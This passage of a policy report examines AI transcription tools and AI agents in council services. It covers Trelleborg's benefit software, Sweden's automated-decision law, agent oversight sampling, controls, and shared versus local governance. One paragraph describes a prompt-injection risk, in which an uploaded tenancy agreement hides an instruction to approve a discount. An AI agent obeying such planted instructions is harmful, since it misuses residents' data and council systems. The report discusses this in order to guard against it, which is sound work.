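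Minute was closed to new authorities by September 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*. MHCLG is developing Local Transcribe, a successor for frontline services that builds on Minute. MHCLG believes councils are wasting money by each exploring and vetting similar products, and that they risk getting locked in to a supplier while the market is still changing quickly.

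In July 2026, MHCLG Digital was preparing to trial Local Transcribe with partner councils, and the tool was not yet in general use (*Building Local Transcribe for local government*, 2026). The team was measuring how the councils worked before the trial so that it could judge the tool's effect from the first day. It was also building automatic checks to monitor quality and bias continuously, instead of occasional manual reviews.

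| Tool | Developer | Availability | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Notes | Beam | On sale | Pilots in individual councils, such as Dumfries and Galloway |
| Copilot | Microsoft | On sale | Varies by council; Lancashire's headline figure is hours saved |
| Minute | i.AI | Closed to new authorities by September 2026 | Trial with 400 users; questionnaire answered by 22 councils |
| Local Transcribe | MHCLG | Trial in preparation in July 2026 | Continuous checks of quality and bias planned |

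Continuous checks would be a clear improvement on most council pilots, but they shouldn't completely replace manual review. Automatic checks often use one language model to assess another's output, and both may miss the same errors. Checks that start from the transcript also can't detect speech recognition errors, such as "can't" transcribed as "can". Having people compare a small sample with the recordings would show how far to trust the automatic results.

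A publicly built tool has other advantages. Outsiders can read Minute's code, and a ministry has less reason than a company to hide a disappointing error rate. But outsiders can't tell from the code how the underlying language model learned to summarise, so a public tool could have the same bias as a commercial one. Government also tends to measure these tools by the hours they save. Justice Transcribe, a similar tool that the Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service built for probation officers, could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*.

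The Ada Lovelace Institute wants more varied pilots and a national centre to evaluate AI in public services. It also recommends that councils register their transcription tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and make AI-generated care records easy to identify. Labels on the records would help a judge or a care leaver more than a register entry, which shows only that the council uses such a tool somewhere.

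Councils can't wait for a national centre, since dozens already use these tools. MHCLG could help them sooner by testing Magic Notes, Copilot and Local Transcribe on the same acted visits, with a range of accents and background noise, and publishing the errors each one makes. Parker says buyers currently have no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy or bias. The ministry will need a test like this for its own product anyway.

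## AI agents in council services

An AI agent uses other software to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, without anyone approving each step. A social worker can read an AI-drafted note before it goes into a record, but an agent may change a resident's address or close an application before staff look at it. Few councils have experience with agents, but one Swedish municipality let much simpler software make decisions about people's income as early as 2017. People then disputed who had made the decisions and whether outsiders could see how they were made.

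### Trelleborg's benefit software

Trelleborg, in the far south of Sweden, has about 46,000 residents. A caseworker there handled each person's first application for social assistance, and software processed the repeat applications that recipients must submit every month. The software worked through a decision tree, a fixed series of questions, and checked the answers against records such as tax agency income data and state health insurance payments. Like Avola in the Netherlands, it applied rules that people had written and did not learn from old cases.

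The number of caseworkers dealing with applications fell from eleven to three. A profile published by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) reports that handling time fell from ten days to one. Faster handling helps someone waiting for rent money, but it doesn't show how many of the decisions were right. About 450 people stopped needing social assistance in 2017, compared with 168 five years earlier. The municipality attributed this to a wider programme for the long-term unemployed as well as the software.

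Staff at first called the software a robot and named it Ernst, but later preferred the term "automated handling". The project leader argued that the decisions were not fully automated, because a civil servant judged whether each applicant was available for work and each case had a named official accountable for it. The distinction mattered because Swedish municipalities were allowed to automate the preparation of a decision but not the decision itself.

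Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union for social workers, disagreed. In 2018 its chief economist, Simon Vinge, asked the municipality for "meaningful information" about how the software reached decisions, in terms a non-programmer would understand. Staff showed him a short film. He then asked for pictures of the screens caseworkers used, waited almost a year, and complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, who supervise public authorities. After that he received one screenshot of the decision tree. He had still heard nothing from the Ombudsmen by the autumn of 2020. The union also argued that the robot's decisions were illegal because the municipality's rules on who may make which decisions did not mention software.

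Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, asked for the source code of a Swedish municipality's software. The municipality did not provide it, and the Danish company that had written it sent him back to the municipality. He took the case to an administrative court of appeal, relying on the right to see official documents, which Sweden has had since 1766. In February 2020 the court ruled in his favour because the municipality owned the software and releasing the code would harm nobody. Most councils, however, license standard products, and a court might well protect a supplier's commercial interest in those.

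Journalists at the newspaper Dagens Samhälle then asked for the code too. The municipality forwarded the request to the company, which sent the files without anyone checking them for personal data. The files contained names, identity numbers and details of older people's home care. The municipality had won praise for its innovation but had no safe way to show people how the software worked.

### Sweden changes the law

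Swedish municipalities had no legal basis for automated decisions before 1 July 2022, according to *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och ny lag om proportionella val i kommuner och regioner* (2022), a circular from SKR, the national association of municipalities and regions. State agencies already had this power, and the government (Regeringen) extended it to municipalities with the bill *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (2022). A municipal committee of politicians may now delegate a type of decision to an "automated decision function", much as it already could to an employee.

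The bill describes an automated decision as one in which no official takes an active part in the individual case. By that test, a civil servant's fresh judgement about whether the applicant is available for work might make the decision human, but just putting a civil servant's name on the file, as Trelleborg did, does not.

The committee remains responsible for decisions it delegates to software. It has to check that the law permits automation, assess the risks before delegating and monitor the results afterwards. It can take back a single case or withdraw the whole delegation at any time. It also needs staff with the authority to correct mistakes and handle cases the software can't process.

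Swedish councils may not automate some decisions. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023), which contains the wording in force since January 2024, excludes procurement, schemes that authorise providers or let residents choose among them, decisions that nobody can appeal, and decisions that a court can review only for legality. EU data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects on them, unless national law allows such decisions and provides suitable safeguards. The Swedish government thought that the country's administrative law provided these safeguards where people can see their file, respond to the evidence, have errors corrected and appeal in full. Lund University's law faculty noted that others had questioned this view.

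Within those limits, committees must decide for themselves what to automate. The bill suggests starting with decisions that follow clear rules and rest on information from the applicant. Software could approve the applications that meet the rules and pass the rest to staff. SKR adds that some laws effectively require a person, for example where a child has the right to be heard. The guidance is less clear on fixed conditions such as residence or distance, which the bill seems to treat as suitable for automation but SKR cites as reasons against it.

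The law is much clearer about who is responsible than about how anyone can check the software. The Ombudsmen, the union and two universities asked for more transparency, including access to source code and algorithms. The government replied that this was a question for the whole public sector and did not belong in the bill. It also rejected a proposal to require the full council, not just a committee, to approve each delegation. A committee can therefore delegate a type of decision to software without a debate in the full council.

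The municipality of Sundsvall aimed to make its first automated decision on the day the law changed, according to its *Snabbare och bättre service med automatiserade beslut* (2022). It planned to use automation only where the rules were clear, and drew up a common guideline for its departments beforehand.

English law gives councils less guidance. The Local Government Act 1972 lets them delegate functions to a committee, an officer or another authority, but it does not mention software. A council that wants an AI agent to refuse applications would face much less legal risk if an officer refused them instead.

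### What agents do in 2026

Unlike Trelleborg's software, which always followed the same steps, an agent chooses its steps as it goes. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step, according to *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government.

The shift to AI agents can be gradual. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers, describes five phases. AI first helps staff with single tasks such as drafting, then keeps track of a conversation. In the third phase, which NASCIO considers the tipping point, it takes small actions such as filling in a form or routing a document for approval. It later manages whole processes across several systems, and finally starts work before anyone asks. A product may move to the next phase only because staff have given it more permissions.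 Since this involves no new purchase, neither a tender nor a review of new purchases would catch the change.

Eight states told NASCIO that they had some agentic tools in production. Amy Glasscock, who wrote the report, declined to name them when StateScoop asked, and said states were using agents "with a lot of oversight still". The number has probably grown since March, when the report came out. Most of the examples with names attached are pilots or plans:

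| Place | What the AI does or would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Eight unnamed US states | Not disclosed | In production |
| Texas transport department | Assigns complaints to staff and balances their workload | Pilot |
| Virginia | Searches regulations for conflicts with statutes and for redundant text | Pilot ordered in July 2025 |
| Alaska | Completes transactions with the state on a resident's behalf | Under consideration |
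| Tennessee | Flags payroll errors, delays in procurement and possible fraud | Sought in new finance software |
| London boroughs | Prepares social care, council tax and information requests for staff | Design work completed |

These American examples are states, which have more staff than most cities. Quinlan (2026) reports in *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* that cities are trying out chatbots connected to their map databases. An assistant that only reads a map can't change anyone's records, though it can still give wrong answers, as New York's business chatbot did.

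London boroughs became interested in agents partly because residents increasingly use AI to write freedom of information requests, challenges to parking fines and complicated council tax enquiries, and the boroughs worry about the volume. *Agentic AI in Council Services*, a paper by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), describes a project LOTI began in April 2026. Service leads from several boroughs mapped how they handle information requests, council tax enquiries and first contacts with adult social care. LOTI then worked with Barking and Dagenham Council and techUK, a trade body for technology companies, on ways to build or buy agents.

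LOTI recommends one reusable "pre-case handling layer" instead of a separate agent for each service. It would guide residents through a request, ask for missing evidence, summarise what they sent, flag risks and pass everything to staff. The project produced service maps and estimated timetables, not a live agent. The design sensibly leaves decisions to staff, but the preparation can still affect the outcome. For example, a confused older man may give up if the agent keeps asking him for documents, so staff never decide whether he should get care. Boroughs should therefore count the people who abandon a request as well as those who complete one.

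Nobody seems to have publicly named a council where an AI agent decides who gets a benefit or care. Some councils may already have agents that take smaller steps, especially agents added by upgrades to existing software.

### A refusal that nobody made

Suppose an English council uses an agent for council tax enquiries. A woman asks for the 25% discount for people who live alone, and the agent takes these steps:

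1. It finds her council tax account.
2. It checks the electoral register, which still lists the previous tenant at her address.
3. It asks her to prove that she lives alone.
4. It sends the message to an email address she no longer uses.
5. It closes the request after 14 days without a reply.

The resident keeps paying the full bill, which is a third more than she owes. Each step in handling her request looks reasonable on its own, and none is a refusal, so an officer who checked all the week's refusals would not find her case. She also has no decision letter to appeal against. The council could avoid this by treating the closure of a request as a decision, giving reasons for it and making an officer responsible for it.

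The agent also combined data from two databases that different teams maintain. The electoral services team may not know that its old entries now affect tax bills. If the agent can also write to databases, one wrong match could spread to several services, where each change would appear to come from an authorised account.

An agent with access to several systems is also a more attractive target. NASCIO warns that attackers can manipulate agents into exposing sensitive data or misusing systems they have permission to use. For instance, someone could upload a tenancy agreement containing a hidden instruction to approve the discount. The agent might follow that instruction, whereas a caseworker would ignore it.

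Supplier updates are a bigger problem for an agent than for a tool that only gives advice. After an update, the agent might close requests after seven days, or consult another database first, while the wording of its messages stays the same. A test that compares only the answers would miss these changes. The council needs a copy of its systems with invented residents, where it can run the same 200 enquiries through the old and new versions and compare every action. NASCIO describes agents as remembering earlier interactions and adjusting their behaviour, so the council should repeat the test regularly even when the supplier has changed nothing.

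### How much can staff review?

Suppose this agent handles 2,000 enquiries a week and takes 12 actions on each, or 24,000 in total. Reviewing all of them would take about 258 hours:

| Action | Number a week | Time to review one | Hours to review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | 14,000 | 15 seconds | 58 |
| Send a message | 6,000 | 1 minute | 100 |
| Change a record | 3,600 | 1 minute | 60 |
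| Refuse or close a request | 400 | 6 minutes | 40 |
| Total | 24,000 | | 258 |

Reviewing the agent's work on all 2,000 enquiries would be full-time work for seven people on a 37-hour week. If staff needed eight minutes to handle each enquiry themselves, they could do them all in 267 hours. Full review would therefore save almost no staff time, so a council that promises full review will probably either stop using the agent or stop reading carefully.

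A better plan is for one officer to approve all 400 refusals and closures before they take effect, which takes 40 hours. A second officer reviews 100 randomly chosen enquiries from the first message to the last action, which takes 13 hours at just under eight minutes each. The total is 53 hours, about a fifth of the work of full review. The second officer should review whole enquiries because the individual actions can all look fine, as in the woman's case.

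The random sample is good at finding common faults but slow to find rare ones. If a fault affects one enquiry in 100, or 20 a week, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

because each affected enquiry has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample. After four weeks the chance is 98%, but by then the fault has affected 80 households. If it affects one enquiry in 1,000, the weekly chance is only about 10%, and after half a year there is still a 7% chance that no reviewer has come across it.

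Automatic alerts can help councils notice sudden changes. If the agent normally closes 300 requests a week and closes 500 in the week after an update, the council should stop it and find out why. The alerts take almost no staff time once someone has set the thresholds.

The 40 hours of approvals are worth the money only if officers look at the original evidence. An officer who sees "no reply received" and clicks "approve" won't notice that the email address was wrong. Social workers who skimmed AI-generated notes had much the same problem. The council could add a few invented cases with known errors to the queue every week and record how many the officers catch. If they catch only four out of ten, the council should reduce their caseload or show them more of the evidence.

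### Limits, logs and a way to stop

When people no longer direct each step, the boundaries they set in advance become much more important. NASCIO recommends treating agents as "powerful but untrusted by default" and lists controls from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The council in the example could apply and extend them like this:

| Control | Setting for the council tax agent |
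|---|---|
| Minimum permissions | Can read tax accounts and the electoral register, but not social care files; can change only contact details and moving dates |
| Human approval | An officer approves every refusal, closure and refund |
| Limits on use | Stops after 40 actions on one enquiry or when it reaches a daily spending cap |
| Temporary access | Its login expires when the enquiry ends |
| Logs | Record every action, the evidence used and the software version, in a place the agent can't edit |
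| Named owner | The head of revenues is responsible for the agent and can suspend it |
| Tested stop | Staff switch it off four times a year and handle enquiries themselves for a day |

NASCIO also recommends checking an agent's plan against security rules before it acts, and running its code in an isolated environment. These controls come from computer security, so NASCIO's examples of actions that need approval reflect security risks. They are deleting data, transferring funds and publishing content. Closing a benefit claim falls under none of these, but it can harm a resident more than deleting a file. Councils should therefore extend the approval requirement to any action that could cause someone to lose money or help. They should also make someone who runs the service the agent's owner, because an IT manager may not notice that a secure agent is misapplying a discount.

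The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026) gives more attention to what a service is for. The playbook, which the research organisation wrote for state and local agencies, covers oversight, security, transparency and accountability. Agencies that pay cash assistance to poor families can use it to decide where an agent would improve their work and where human review remains essential. It is best to decide this before buying, since a council may conclude that a clearer form would solve the problem without an agent.

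Logs take more effort than the table suggests. A year of this agent's work would produce about 1.25 million entries, and when a resident complains, someone has to turn a dozen of them into an explanation. The council should practise this with a few invented complaints before launch. Logs also create a privacy risk, as Trelleborg shows, because logs full of personal data could easily be released in response to a freedom of information request.

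Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. If a faulty update has changed 900 moving dates, the council needs the old dates and a list of the bills sent. It also needs about seven full-time staff to handle the 2,000 weekly enquiries by hand. Trelleborg went from eleven caseworkers to three, so even a short software failure could have left many people waiting for money.

### The case for shared oversight

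Many councils will probably use the same few agents, so it makes little sense for each to discover the same faults separately. Suppose 20 councils use the agent in the example, and each reviews 100 of its 2,000 enquiries a week. In the first week, each council has about a 10% chance of finding a fault that affects one enquiry in 1,000, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of them finds it. If the councils share their results, the others will learn of it too.

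Councils are also short of people who could build the test systems and read the logs. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, makes this argument in *Governing in the Age of AI* (Atkinson, Boroda and Gottesman, 2025). Digital and data staff make up 2% of the local government workforce, against a public-sector benchmark of 4%. A few suppliers dominate the market for each service's main systems, charge extra for access to data, and have little reason to improve their products. Councils keep each system for a median of ten years.

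Atkinson and colleagues propose a Devolved AI Service, which councils would own and central government would fund at first. Councils would later pay subscriptions, and the service would sell its tools abroad. It would set common standards, build and test tools, help evaluate their safety, negotiate with suppliers for councils as a group, and borrow staff from councils. A steering group with rotating members from councils and combined authorities would set its priorities. Council ownership is the best part of the plan because it would give councils more influence than they have over a ministry's tools.

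The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* found that state security chiefs in the United States are significantly less confident in local governments' ability to protect public data than in their own. A small city that gives an agent access to five databases may have no one who can tell whether an attacker has taken control of the agent. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, encourage cities and states to join federal, state and local collaborations that offer technical help, shared toolkits and legal frameworks.

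But the proposed British service would be much better at promoting AI than at overseeing it. Atkinson and colleagues want every council to adopt an "AI co-worker" in services such as adult social care. Extrapolating from one council's data, they estimate that AI could save councils in England and Wales £8 billion a year. They also complain that information governance teams, which protect residents' data, can block innovation because they fear litigation. Those teams may sometimes be too cautious, but their staff are among the few people in a council whose job includes saying no. The service would have good reasons to overlook its agent's faults, because it would have built the agent, would need subscriptions and would hope to export it.

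### The case for keeping it local

Elected councils decide who gets a local discount, how quickly to chase a debt and how much evidence to ask for. An AI agent applies those choices thousands of times a week. If a national body sets a 14-day limit for closing requests, residents who object can't change it by voting out their councillors. English councils have already had a similar problem with the national welfare department's lists of suspect housing benefit claims, which they must work through but can't correct.

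Many faults are also local. The woman in the example lost her discount because of an old entry in one council's electoral register. A clerk who knows that the register is out of date after every summer, when students move, might have predicted the problem, but tests on invented residents at a national centre would never have found it.

Central approval can also make councils less careful, and an error in a shared agent affects every council that uses it at once. If a faulty update wrongly closed 20 requests a week at one council, it would wrongly close 4,000 a week across 200 similar councils.

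Higher levels of government are not always better equipped. Only 25% of US state chief information officers had dedicated funding for AI in a 2025 survey, according to Smart Cities Dive. State security chiefs doubt local governments, but they have also become less confident in themselves. NASCIO and Deloitte found that the share of chiefs who felt very or extremely confident about protecting public data fell from 48% in 2022 to 22% in 2026. The Swedish government acknowledged that automated systems can be complex and expensive, but held that local self-government entitles each municipality to decide how far to automate and whether to work with others.

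The two arguments are mostly about different tasks. A shared body should test products and supplier updates, because faults in these affect every customer. Each council should decide what its agent may do, approve consequential actions, review a sample of its own cases and keep the power to switch the agent off. LOTI's reusable layer could work like this, with one design for London and separate permissions in each borough.

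The shared body would need two rules that the Tony Blair Institute's plan does not emphasise. First, councils should have to report serious faults within a day or so of finding them, because a council has little incentive to warn others once it has fixed its own problem. Second, the people who test an agent should not work for the team that builds it or have a stake in how many councils sign up.
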